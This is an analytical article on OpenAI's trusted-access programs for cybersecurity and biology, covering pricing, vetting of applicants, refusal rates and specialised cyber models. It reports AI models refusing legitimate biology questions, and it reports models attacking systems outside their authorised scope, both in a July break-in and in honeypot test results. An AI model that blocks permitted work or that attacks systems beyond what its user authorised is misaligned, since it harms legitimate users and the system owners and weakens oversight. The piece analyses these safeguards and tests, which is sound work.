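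The sum then grew a hundredfold. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a $1 billion program on 3 September. The money covers subsidised access to Daybreak models and products, training, technical support and partnerships, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI wants recipients to use up the money within six months. It is starting in the United States and gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and the maintainers of open-source software.

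These organisations have long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their defences, as Axios pointed out. A discount solves only the money problem. A small water company with no security specialist can't do much with a list of 80 possible flaws, even if the list is free. OpenAI seems to recognise this, since it is also running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps thousands of public bodies with cybersecurity. The pilot will give an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders guided training and practical help with checking and fixing flaws.

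Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* describes the billion as credit against OpenAI's own products, so a recipient can't spend it on a new firewall or another engineer. If OpenAI values the credits at its normal prices, they cost the company less than $1 billion to provide, because those prices presumably include a margin. Recipients of subsidised access may still have to pay something, and OpenAI hasn't published how much of the bill it will cover for each organisation. Filling in the form, OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, doesn't guarantee funding or access to a model.

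Spending so much so quickly may also be hard. In September, 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. A billion dollars split equally among them would be $500,000 each over six months. Many of them are also security and defence companies outside the priority groups. To reach its target, OpenAI would have to sign up many small organisations or find some very heavy users. The six months end in early March 2027, and OpenAI has not yet reported how much recipients have used.

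### Sponsorship and prices in biology

OpenAI has never given a comparable figure for Rosalind Biodefense. It hasn't published a total budget, a typical award, the number of developers it will sponsor or how long the sponsorship lasts, so the program might be worth tens of thousands of dollars or tens of millions.

OpenAI has since added another form of free access in biology, the Rosalind Academic Plan, which it introduced on 15 October in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. Eligible laboratories at US universities get free user accounts but no API access or credits, according to OpenAI's help page for the model, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. A laboratory that wants to connect GPT-Rosalind to its own software therefore needs a different route, such as Rosalind Biodefense if the work is defensive.

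The largest published sum in the life sciences comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In September it announced more than $125 million in grants to create and preserve scientific data sets (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*). Some of the data concern epidemiology and could help with outbreaks. But the grants are not part of Rosalind Biodefense and do not pay for use of OpenAI's models.

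Everyone else pays by the token, a short piece of text that is often only part of a word. GPT-Rosalind came out of preview on 11 September, and OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) that published prices would apply from 5 October. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price page then listed $5 per million tokens sent to the model and $25 per million tokens it produces. The newer GPT-6 Rosalind costs three times as much, according to the November version of the same page. The table combines these prices with the rates for business customers in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card*.

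| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, for ordinary business customers | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, through Daybreak Blue | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber | $12.50 | $75 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | $20 | $100 |
| GPT-Rosalind, 5.5 series | $5 | $25 |
| GPT-6 Rosalind, through the API | $15 | $75 |
| GPT-6 Rosalind, in ChatGPT Work and Codex, until at least 31 December | $10 | $50 |

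Suppose a laboratory gives the model 2 million tokens of research papers and data, and gets 200,000 tokens back. This would cost $15 with the older GPT-Rosalind and $45 with GPT-6 Rosalind through the API. A security team would pay $60 for the same amount of text with GPT-6 Cyber. (These figures ignore the discount for text that the system has already processed and the surcharge for very long requests.)

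OpenAI doesn't charge for approval, since Daybreak Blue members pay the same for GPT-5.6 Sol as other business customers. But it charges extra for its newest specialised models. GPT-6 Cyber costs twice as much as Astra, and GPT-6 Rosalind's API price is one and a half times Astra's.

Government agencies pay half price for Daybreak Blue but the standard price for Daybreak Red. OpenAI lists a 10% surcharge for using GPT-6 Rosalind through its FedRAMP service, which meets the US government's security standard for cloud computing. It applies the same surcharge to its mainline models. The published FedRAMP price suggests that OpenAI is ready to sell GPT-6 Rosalind to federal agencies, but it isn't evidence that any of them has bought it.

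### Why the two fields get such different sums

Almost every organisation has computers to defend, and most could find some use for a model that checks code. Far fewer people develop vaccines or screen DNA, so it isn't fair to infer from the thousandfold difference that OpenAI cares a thousand times more about hackers than about pandemics. If OpenAI divided a billion dollars of GPT-Rosalind credits among 100 laboratories, each could run about 220,000 jobs of the size in the example above, even at the higher price, which is more answers than any laboratory could check, let alone test.

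Credits also pay for a larger share of the work in cybersecurity than in biodefense. A model can find a flaw in a program, write a fix and test it, all on a computer. A vaccine needs physical work, and for that OpenAI looks to governments in its June paper and offers no money of its own. It's reasonable for an AI company not to build vaccine factories, but it means even generous free access covers a small part of the cost of a countermeasure.

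Governments may not make up the difference. Trump's budget request for 2027 would cut $356 million from the federal office responsible for health emergencies and end a program that prepares hospitals for them, although Buntz noted that it would not cut work on countermeasures or the national stockpile. Public laboratories and small developers depend heavily on such budgets. Drug companies have more to spend, but they will mostly use GPT-Rosalind to look for drugs they can sell every year rather than treatments for pathogens that may never appear.

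In cybersecurity, OpenAI can expect to earn back some of its money from subsidised users who later pay and from security vendors. On the web page for its *Daybreak Cyber partner program*, OpenAI invites vendors to build the models into their products and services, and by September vendors had announced more than 35 of them. Smaller organisations can use the models through these offerings if they can afford the vendor's fee.

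OpenAI doesn't normally allow this in biology. According to OpenAI, approved organisations may use GPT-Rosalind through the API for internal research, but may not put it into products for their own customers. Under a strict reading of that rule, Fourth Eon could use GPT-Rosalind to develop and test its screening software, but the software could not call the model when a DNA supplier submits an order. That is an odd restriction for a program meant to produce working tools. OpenAI may have made an exception for the developers it sponsors, but it hasn't published one.

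The restriction has a sensible purpose, because a product that passes outsiders' questions to GPT-Rosalind would let people use the model without approval. But a screening service could accept only DNA sequences and return only risk ratings, which would make it much harder to misuse. Allowing such products would give biodefense developers something closer to what security vendors already have.

They would still need somebody to pay for the model once the sponsorship ended. A security vendor can add the cost to its subscription price, but a public-health team that gives its outbreak-warning tool away has no subscription income, and Rosalind Biodefense favours projects that share their results as widely as possible. If the tool sends GPT-6 Rosalind 100 jobs a day of the size in the earlier example, it would cost about $1.6 million a year at the API price. OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty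 by stating how long it will sponsor a tool after launch.

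## How applicants are vetted, and who is left out

OpenAI reviews applicants before granting trusted access, even if they already have a subscription or a signed contract. In cybersecurity, it verifies the identity of the person or organisation and requires them to have authority over the systems they test. In biology, it checks the institution itself and how well the institution supervises the people who will use the model.

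### Applying for cyber access as an individual

Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue, the lower tier. They must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. OpenAI then takes them through these steps:

1. The applicant signs in to the account they want to use and opens a checklist.
2. They set up stronger account security, including a hardware key. (OpenAI eventually gave existing members until 1 October to do this.)
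3. They prove their identity through Persona, an outside company that checks identity documents.
4. They choose the key they will use for Daybreak, and look up the result.

Completing every step doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

Members must work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. But OpenAI doesn't list proof of permission among the things it asks for, so it seems to rely on the member's word. Checking permission in advance would be hard, since a penetration tester may have a new client every week. Approval therefore doesn't establish that what a member calls "my code" is theirs, though OpenAI does know whose account to close if it isn't.

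### Organisations, governments and the upper tier

Any employee can start a company's application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the company's security capabilities and planned defensive work. One application covers both the API and the company's ChatGPT and Codex accounts.

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona then emails the company's contact person and asks them to complete a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate counterpart of the identity checks that banks run on new customers. OpenAI then runs its own "eligibility and suitability checks" and decides whether the company qualifies for Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red or both. The Persona check can help establish that a company exists and who represents it, but OpenAI says very little about how it judges suitability.

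Governments apply through a separate form. Gold's CNN article *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* reported in the spring that OpenAI was opening its cyber program to vetted government bodies, from federal agencies to local offices. Since the September agreement with the General Services Administration, every verified US government body qualifies for Blue, so vetting at that tier mostly means confirming that an applicant is a government body.

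Daybreak Red, the upper tier, requires a separate approval with stronger verification. Individuals can't apply for it, although OpenAI says some may have access as an exception. GPT-6 Cyber, the strongest model in that tier, requires another approval, so a company approved for Red may still not have access to that model.

These rules are stricter than the earlier ones for people who work alone. When OpenAI launched the program in February, it invited "security researchers and teams" to express interest in more permissive models, and in April it included vetted researchers among the first users of GPT-5.4-Cyber. A freelance researcher could ask for the specialised model then, but would now have to apply through an organisation.

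Security consultancies may also have trouble telling whether they qualify. OpenAI lets members test other people's systems with explicit permission, which is what consultancies do. But its enterprise guide limits Daybreak to internal work, excluding "externally offered security services", and OpenAI refers companies with externally facing work to its partner program. A small firm whose own staff test a client's network could reasonably read these rules as either allowing or excluding that work.

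### Applying for biology access

OpenAI has four application routes in biology, apart from the one for government teams. None is for a person applying on their own behalf.

| Route | Who can apply | Who handles the application |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-Rosalind** | Eligible organisations worldwide | A verified member with authority to represent the organisation. An owner or administrator must accept the terms and prices at the end. |
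| **Rosalind Academic Plan** | Laboratories at US universities that have no Enterprise agreement with OpenAI | The head of the laboratory or a designated lead |
| **Trusted Access for Biology Research** | Organisations that want to use mainline models, including those with no OpenAI account yet | Somebody who can prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply |
| **Rosalind Biodefense** | Teams developing defensive tools | The project's main contact |

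For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI set three tests, which it spelled out in OpenAI's *Request access*, the form it used during the preview:

- **Beneficial use.** The organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, such as improving public health or biodefense.
- **Governance and safety oversight.** It must have a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who is accountable for safety.
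- **Controlled access.** It must admit only people with a defined and approved need, give them no more access than they require, remove it promptly when they no longer need it, and protect accounts from theft.

The person submitting the form also had to pass a government ID check and provide basic information about the business.

Only the first test concerns the research itself. A large drug company probably meets most of the others already, because it has trade secrets to protect and regulators to satisfy. An excellent virologist with two students and a shared computer may meet none of them. Still, OpenAI has reason to set these tests, because an institution with working oversight has some chance of noticing harmful laboratory work, which OpenAI can't see, and can bar the person responsible from the building.

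OpenAI has relaxed the rules about which institutions can apply. At first it accepted only Enterprise customers in the United States. In June it opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide and began offering an OpenAI-managed workspace to qualified organisations without an Enterprise account, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*. OpenAI now also sorts approved organisations into two tiers, and those in the lower tier, Discovery, need another review to move up to Research.

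How a university biologist gets access to GPT-Rosalind depends on whether their university has an Enterprise agreement with OpenAI. If it does, the biologist goes through the university. For example, WashU IT, the computing department of Washington University in St. Louis, announced that it would give the university's researchers GPT-Rosalind through a dedicated workspace. If there is no such agreement, the head of a US laboratory can apply for the Academic Plan. Approval doesn't extend to other laboratories at the university, even if their members have the same kind of university email address.

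The form for mainline models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, has similar governance conditions. The research must fit the institution's mission. OpenAI asks customers to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as periodic access reviews, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the program. Customers must also report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours. These requirements are a lot of administration for a small laboratory that mainly wants help with data analysis.

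The Rosalind Biodefense application resembles a grant proposal. Applicants explain what problem their team is working on, why AI would help and what success would look like. They also answer questions about biosecurity, access controls and the team's readiness, in up to 2,500 characters each, or roughly 400 words. OpenAI therefore judges the project's merit as well as the institution's trustworthiness. It reviews proposals as they arrive and contacts the teams that qualify. It doesn't give detailed feedback on rejected proposals, but teams can revise and resubmit them.

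### What a good check would do to 10,000 applicants

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many applicants it rejects or how often it is wrong, but invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 10 of them malicious, and a check catches 95% of the malicious applicants but wrongly rejects 5% of the others. It would stop nine or ten malicious applicants and turn away about 500 legitimate ones.

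| Illustration | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 10 | 9,990 |
| Rejected, on average | 9.5 | 499.5 |
| Admitted, on average | 0.5 | 9,490.5 |

Only about one admitted user in 19,000 is malicious, which is a good result for safety. But about 98% of the people the check rejects are honest, because honest applicants far outnumber malicious ones, so a rejection is weak evidence that someone is dangerous. The check also admits half a malicious user on average, which still means a 40% chance of admitting at least one if its errors are independent.

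OpenAI could make the check stricter. If it caught 99% of malicious applicants and wrongly rejected 10% of the others, it would admit 0.1 malicious applicants on average instead of 0.5, and turn away 999 legitimate ones instead of about 500. Whether the stricter check is worth it depends on how much damage one malicious user could do. It would be easier to justify for a model that could help design a pathogen than for one that finds software flaws, particularly if attackers can find the same flaws with other tools.

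In August, OpenAI told cyber applicants that its verification "does not support retries or appeals", but a refused applicant can now try again if the system offers another attempt. Retries look well worth allowing, at least in cybersecurity. If everyone in the illustration had up to three independent attempts, the check would turn away only about one legitimate applicant, while the average number of malicious users admitted would rise from 0.5 to 1.4.

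Real errors are not independent from one attempt to the next, however. If the software can't read a particular country's passports, an honest applicant from that country will fail every time. A criminal with several stolen identities can use a different one each time. Retries without human review would then help the criminal more than the honest applicant.

The 95% figure is also generous for an identity check alone, which can catch people who lie about who they are but not somebody with a genuine passport and bad intentions. OpenAI needs its other criteria and its monitoring after approval to catch that person.

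### Researchers without the right institution

Biologists have complained on OpenAI's user forum about being excluded. Their posts are individual accounts of what exclusion is like. They can't show how common the problem is, because people whose applications went smoothly rarely start a thread about it.

In the thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a subscriber of about three years described relying on Codex to work through the night before a deadline in August. It stopped and displayed a warning about biological research and an invitation to apply for trusted access. The subscriber argued that the restrictions would further disadvantage scientists in Brazil and other countries where laboratories already have less equipment and computing power. A virologist in Taiwan, who paid for a personal account, replied that their university had no institutional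 account through which to apply. One blocked question in the thread was whether the acidity inside cells changes while a virus replicates, which seems reasonable for a virologist to ask.

csernab, in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research*, reported getting the same warning while debugging code and searching for papers, and thought that trusted access was available only in the United States or was hard for individuals to obtain. The first part is mostly out of date. GPT-Rosalind is now open to organisations worldwide, and OpenAI lists no US-only condition on its form for mainline models, though the free Academic Plan does exclude foreign laboratories. The second part is right, and it doesn't depend on anybody's testimony, because OpenAI's own forms require an organisation.

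OpenAI responds that these requirements help it distinguish "credible, well-governed life-sciences users" from people with no legitimate scientific need. Researchers who don't qualify can still use mainline models with the usual safeguards and OpenAI's free life-sciences plugin. That is reasonable for someone who needs help finding a data set, but it doesn't help the virologist in Taiwan, because the usual safeguards block the virologist's questions.

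In the same thread, an immunology PhD student in the United States proposed that OpenAI instead vet individual biologists once a year, using some combination of a background check, transcripts or grant numbers, an automatic search for their publications, and a questionnaire. The student conceded that the background check would be easiest for US citizens.

Another OpenAI program, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, already accepts applications from individual faculty members and postdoctoral researchers in supported countries who have published relevant research in the past three years. Biology is an eligible field. The program doesn't grant access to GPT-Rosalind, and the PhD student would be too junior for it, but it shows that OpenAI can check an individual scientist's affiliation and publications.

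A list of publications shows that an applicant has expertise, but not that anyone oversees their work. A published virologist working from a personal account may have no oversight, and expertise makes a malicious user more dangerous. The student's proposal would therefore be a poor way to decide who gets OpenAI's most capable biology model. It would work better for modestly reducing refusals on mainline models, for tasks such as debugging analysis code or proofreading a manuscript. Much of the frustration in these threads is about such tasks.

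Individuals can apply for access in cybersecurity, but some report being unable to get or regain it. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, an applicant in Saudi Arabia described trying about ten times with an identity card and a passport. Another forum member suggested checking OpenAI's list of supported countries, which included Saudi Arabia, but that list was for the API, and OpenAI warns that Daybreak isn't available in every region. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, an approved member wrote that they lost access in July because their paid plan had lapsed. They subscribed to the Pro plan and tried again several times, but couldn't get back in.

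### Unclear criteria

Some of OpenAI's criteria are as clear and objective as it promised in April. Applicants can tell whether they are 18, have a paid plan and own the right kind of key. The others are much vaguer. A large security vendor could easily demonstrate an ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem, but it is hard to say how a school district's only security worker would. In biology, a "clear public benefit" might include almost any drug research or only research on neglected diseases, depending on who reads the application.

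Refused applicants learn little about why they were refused. One ChatGPT Plus subscriber reported in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* that OpenAI's system had listed them as eligible before the identity check. Afterwards it displayed a message that their identity "couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible". That message covers different problems, only some of which the applicant could fix. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a decision or give details about the checks behind it.

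Some of this secrecy is justified, because malicious applicants would learn what to hide if OpenAI explained exactly which signals made it suspicious. But OpenAI could tell applicants that their passport photo was blurred, or that their country isn't covered, without helping malicious applicants much.

OpenAI's mistakes strengthen the case for an appeal. The company says it withdrew access from some individual Daybreak Blue members after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. "This was our error," it wrote, and it invited them to reapply without promising to restore their access. This may be what happened to the user in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, who received a welcome email and lost access a day later, although the post doesn't establish the cause. If the fault had let in people who didn't qualify, OpenAI was right to check them again, but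 it could still have told them what had gone wrong.

### A private company deciding who may defend

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) observed in April that OpenAI was shifting its focus from what models can do to who gets the most sensitive capabilities. This shift makes OpenAI's decisions about whom to admit more important.

OpenAI objected in April to deciding centrally who may defend themselves. It also wrote that it wanted to rely on evidence instead of manual decisions. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told CNN that the company shouldn't be "the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools". She contrasted wide access with reserving the tools for the biggest companies that could afford them.

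OpenAI has partly acted on this. Thousands of individual defenders can apply for Blue without knowing anyone at the company, and both small-town governments and federal agencies can qualify. Anthropic's Project Glasswing was much more selective when Baker made her remarks.

But OpenAI has kept the final decision in every tier. It defines the criteria, runs the suitability checks and decides which Red customers get GPT-6 Cyber. Its terms for Trusted Access for Biology Research let it suspend or end access without a refund, "in its sole discretion", when it considers this necessary to protect its services or its business. The clause doesn't break a promise, because it applies to biology customers and the April statement was about cyber defenders. Such clauses are common, and OpenAI needs to be able to cut off a suspected attacker quickly. However, protecting its business is a much broader ground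 than preventing misuse, and the terms don't provide for an independent review.

OpenAI can reply that somebody has to decide who gets access, and that a trusted access program must turn some applicants away. It built the models and would get much of the blame if a customer misused them. People it turns away can also go to a competitor or use an open-weight model, which limits OpenAI's power, but the alternatives may be weaker, and other leading developers restrict the same kinds of work.

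Governments could take over some of these decisions. Baker said that OpenAI would take guidance from the White House, and OpenAI wrote in its April policy paper about working through democratic institutions. A government is more accountable than a company, at least to its own citizens. But the virologist in Taiwan doesn't vote in American elections, and a US agency might be even less willing than OpenAI to approve foreign researchers for sensitive biological work.

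A more modest change would leave admissions with OpenAI but let someone outside the company hear appeals. The reviewer could see the confidential reasons for a refusal without revealing them to the applicant. OpenAI could also publish the number of applications and refusals in each program, by country and type of applicant. Attackers would learn almost nothing from these figures about how to pass vetting.

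## What approval changes in cybersecurity: fewer refusals, then specialised models

Once OpenAI approves a cyber user, it can relax the classifiers around a mainline model so that the model answers more of the user's requests. It can also give the user a specialised model trained to do security work and to refuse less of it. Relaxing the classifiers doesn't remove the refusals trained into the mainline model itself, which are the larger obstacle for the most sensitive security work.

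### One request at three levels of access

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber in May 2026, it published an example of the difference. In it, a user gives the model links about a known flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites, and asks for a proof of concept with instructions. A defender might use one to confirm that the attack no longer works after installing the official fix.

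With default GPT-5.5, the user may get only a notice that the system has flagged the chat and an invitation to apply for trusted access. Or the model may decline to write the attack but offer other help, such as a scanner that finds affected versions or rules for spotting an attack in server logs. That help is enough for a company that only needs to find and update its vulnerable websites. GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the attack and adds a small vulnerable server to test it on.

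The user then asks the model to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines and offers to help check systems that the user's organisation owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a program that would look for weak points at the given address, attack them and record the result. The address is a placeholder, and the model tries the program only on a local test server, which it breaks into. The example therefore shows that the model would prepare an attack on a live target, but not that it carried one out.

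The user's two messages don't show that they have permission to attack the website, and the published answer from GPT-5.5-Cyber doesn't mention permission. A penetration tester with a signed contract would be glad not to be asked about it. But OpenAI seems to rely on the user's word here, as it does when it vets applicants.

### How far relaxed classifiers go

OpenAI chose those two requests as illustrations, so they don't show how often a security team will be refused. In August, OpenAI published a broader measurement called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. It measures how often OpenAI's models complied with requests for advanced work, including exploit chains, login bypasses, and ways to turn a limited account into control of a machine.

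| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no approval | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue adds only half a percentage point. Since OpenAI describes Blue as removing the system-level guardrails around Sol, nearly all the remaining refusals must come from the model's own training. For this kind of request, then, the classifiers mostly block what the model would already refuse.

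OpenAI chose these requests to be harder than the work Blue is for, so the results don't show that Blue is useless. Blue members mostly want to investigate break-ins, analyse malware, review code and check fixes. The classifiers sometimes block such work even though the model would do it, as with the proof of concept in May. Unfortunately, OpenAI didn't publish a completion rate for this everyday work. Most applicants could judge what approval is worth to them better from that rate than from the one for advanced requests.

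One of OpenAI's August examples is a request for a Mac program that reads Chrome's stored cookies without triggering the system's permission prompts. Websites use cookies to recognise people who have logged in, so a thief who copies them can often use the victim's accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with the request, but GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did Sol both with and without Blue.

A penetration tester could use such a program to show a client what an intruder could take from an employee's laptop. But in May, OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities that its safeguards would still block for approved users. The program that GPT-5.6-Cyber did not refuse to write differs from a credential-theft tool only in whose laptop it is run on, which cannot be determined from the request. Completing 95% of these requests makes the model convenient for honest professionals, but it also means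 that refusals would do very little to stop a dishonest customer who had passed the vetting.

The rate measures how often a model complies with requests, not how skilled it is. A model could comply with every request and still write attacks that don't work. OpenAI uses other tests to measure skill, and its specialised models have a more mixed record on those.

### The first two specialised models

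For GPT-5.4-Cyber, its first specialised cyber model, OpenAI both made the model refuse less and added the ability to reverse engineer compiled software. Companies usually deliver programs in compiled form, as instructions for a processor without the readable code their programmers wrote, and criminals deliver malware the same way. To learn what such a program does, an analyst has to work backwards from the instructions, which is slow and needs a lot of training. A hospital could use the model to check a device whose manufacturer won't share its code, and an attacker could use it to look for flaws in the same device.

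Reverse engineering was limited to the highest tiers only briefly. They got GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, and by 7 May OpenAI was listing reverse engineering among the tasks that ordinary members of the program could do with GPT-5.5.

The main change in GPT-5.5-Cyber was that it refused fewer requests. OpenAI warned that the preview would not beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test, and recommended that most teams start with GPT-5.5 with trusted access. The specialised model was mainly for penetration testers and red teams, who rehearse attacks on an organisation to test its defences. OpenAI said that users in early testing had already run automated rehearsed attacks on critical systems and confirmed some serious flaws.

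OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June as part of Daybreak, then the name of a wider effort that included tools for finding and fixing flaws. The Hacker News (2026) listed some of the effort's results that month, including 24 exploits that give an ordinary user of a Linux machine greater control over it, and a 23-year-old memory error in the OpenBSD operating system. It's hard to say how much the model contributed, because Daybreak also included other models, tools and human researchers.

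### GPT-5.6-Cyber: more willing, and better at some jobs

OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on GPT-5.6 Sol. This time it trained the model to refuse less and also to be more skilled, particularly at finding zero-day flaws and linking flaws into exploit chains. OpenAI reported four tests of the model.

| Test | What the model had to do | How GPT-5.6-Cyber did |
|---|---|---|
| **ExploitGym** | Turn a known flaw into an attack that runs the attacker's own code, in a controlled environment | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber |
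| **Zero-day severity test** | Search the current release of an open-source program for unknown flaws, prove the worst possible effect and describe it accurately | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue |
| **Vulnerability Discovery and Report Writing** | Find flaws in a program that contains at least one known flaw, build a working proof of concept and write a good report | Worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, better than GPT-5.5-Cyber |
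| **ExploitBench** | Develop a flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, into a full attack | Worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at the standard 300 turns, with a smaller gap at 600 |

The specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, scored higher than Sol on ExploitGym but lower on ExploitBench, which is harder because more of the software's defences stay on and the model gets less information about the flaw. Sol also used fewer tokens on ExploitBench, and OpenAI noted that GPT-5.6-Cyber generally reasons at greater length.

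OpenAI blames GPT-5.6-Cyber's result in the reporting test on reports that were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, work from these reports to fix flaws, so a thin explanation makes more work for them even when the attack is clever.

OpenAI credits specialised training for GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead on the zero-day severity test, but some of the gap could come from Sol's refusals rather than a lack of skill. The models had to demonstrate the greatest possible damage, and Sol often refuses such requests, even with Blue. OpenAI's announcement doesn't separate the two effects.

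Together, the scores don't support using GPT-5.6-Cyber for everything. It costs more than three times as much per token as Sol and uses more tokens. A team would probably do best to find and report flaws with Sol, and to use GPT-5.6-Cyber when Sol refuses or when the team needs to turn a known flaw into a working attack. OpenAI similarly recommends Blue to most defenders.

Results outside the benchmarks were more impressive. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to investigate V8 and found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could combine. The first was a missing safety check, which could let a malicious website read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch. The second could let an attacker escape the sandbox, the walled-off area of memory meant to contain such damage. Google fixed the problem and gave it a number in the public catalogue of flaws.

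Many people have searched V8 for flaws over the years, so this is good evidence that the model is useful to experts. It's weaker evidence that the specialised training helped, because OpenAI didn't report whether its researchers could have found the same flaws with Sol.

Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said in the announcement that the model had taken less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't managed in weeks of occasional attempts. He also said that fewer refusals helped researchers keep their momentum. He was an early customer whom OpenAI chose to quote, so other customers may have had worse results.

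OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High for cybersecurity, the same as Sol. The safety report for the GPT-5.6 models indicates why neither was rated Critical. According to OpenAI, Sol could find flaws and build parts of attacks, but could not attack hardened targets from start to finish on its own. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at some of the tasks OpenAI had trained it for, but not by enough to change the rating.

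### GPT-6 Cyber: a Critical model

OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, on GPT-6 Astra and rated it Critical, the same rating it had given Astra two months earlier. No specialised model has yet received a higher cyber rating than the mainline model it came from, so the rise from High to Critical came from a stronger base model rather than security training.

Bot Mutiny reported that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber still fails on about half of the known flaws in the test.

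OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Cyber on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The kernel controls which programs can use which parts of the machine. The model reliably triggered 1,724 flaws and turned 948 of them (55%) into working exploits. Shao reported that 588 of the exploited flaws were previously unknown.

In a July study that used the same harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), GPT-5.6 Sol produced working exploits for 166 flaws. The new model did so for more than five times as many.

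All these Linux exploits start from ordinary local access, so the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine. The exploit then gives them root privileges, or complete control of the machine. That is dangerous on a server that many customers share, or as the second step of a larger attack. But a remote attacker couldn't get in with one of these exploits alone.

The Firefox test was closer to a normal security review. OpenAI's researchers used the model to search the browser, and produced evidence and repeatable tests for 81 previously unknown flaws. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated these flaws as high severity, so the result doesn't depend on OpenAI's opinion of its own discoveries. The researchers also showed that 30 known issues were more serious than people had thought. This is useful because developers first fix the flaws they believe are dangerous, and may leave the others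 for months.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the specialised training. On ExploitGym, OpenAI compared two specialised models with different bases, and on Linux it compared a new specialised model with an older mainline one. Either gain could come mostly from Astra. A customer choosing between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra needs a direct comparison of the two, and there is less public evidence on that.

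Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reported two comparisons of GPT-6 Cyber with Astra. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber does better on most cyber tasks. Irregular, the outside laboratory that had also tested Astra, found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true, since a model can win most tests by small margins.

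If Irregular is right, GPT-6 Cyber would be only modestly more capable for a company that can already use Astra with reduced refusals, at twice the price per token. Paying more would make sense only if the company valued the model for long projects, for refusing less, or for being better at avoiding systems it shouldn't touch. Google takes a simpler approach with its Fairwind Program, which, according to Shao, gives vetted defenders its general model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails.

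### Staying within authorised scope

A model that refuses fewer requests needs another safeguard against attacking the wrong system. OpenAI presents GPT-6 Cyber as finding exploitable flaws while staying within the scope its user sets. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model stays within that scope.

The test is called ExploitGym Honeypot, after the decoy systems that defenders set up to catch intruders. According to Riley, OpenAI gives the model a hard task and places other, deliberately vulnerable systems within its reach. Attacking any of them counts as a violation, even if it would help with the task.

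OpenAI first ran the test without the safety instructions it gives the model in normal use. GPT-5.6-Cyber broke the rules in 5.51% of graded runs, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%. When OpenAI added the instructions, it saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

That is a large improvement on a problem that matters a great deal to customers. A penetration tester whose model wanders into a stranger's network may have broken the law. Still, 0.07% is not nothing for software that people run at scale: over 100,000 equally tempting tasks, it would mean about 70 violations. The zero also has a margin of error. If OpenAI did only 1,400 runs with the instructions, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2%. (This is the usual 95% upper limit when nothing goes wrong, three divided by the number of runs.)

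A more serious doubt is whether good behaviour in this test carries over to other situations, since a model can learn to avoid one recognisable kind of trap without learning the general rule. OpenAI had also used a honeypot test for Astra. Six days after publishing Astra's safety report, it revised the report to explain how that test related to the model's training, and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution should apply to GPT-6 Cyber.

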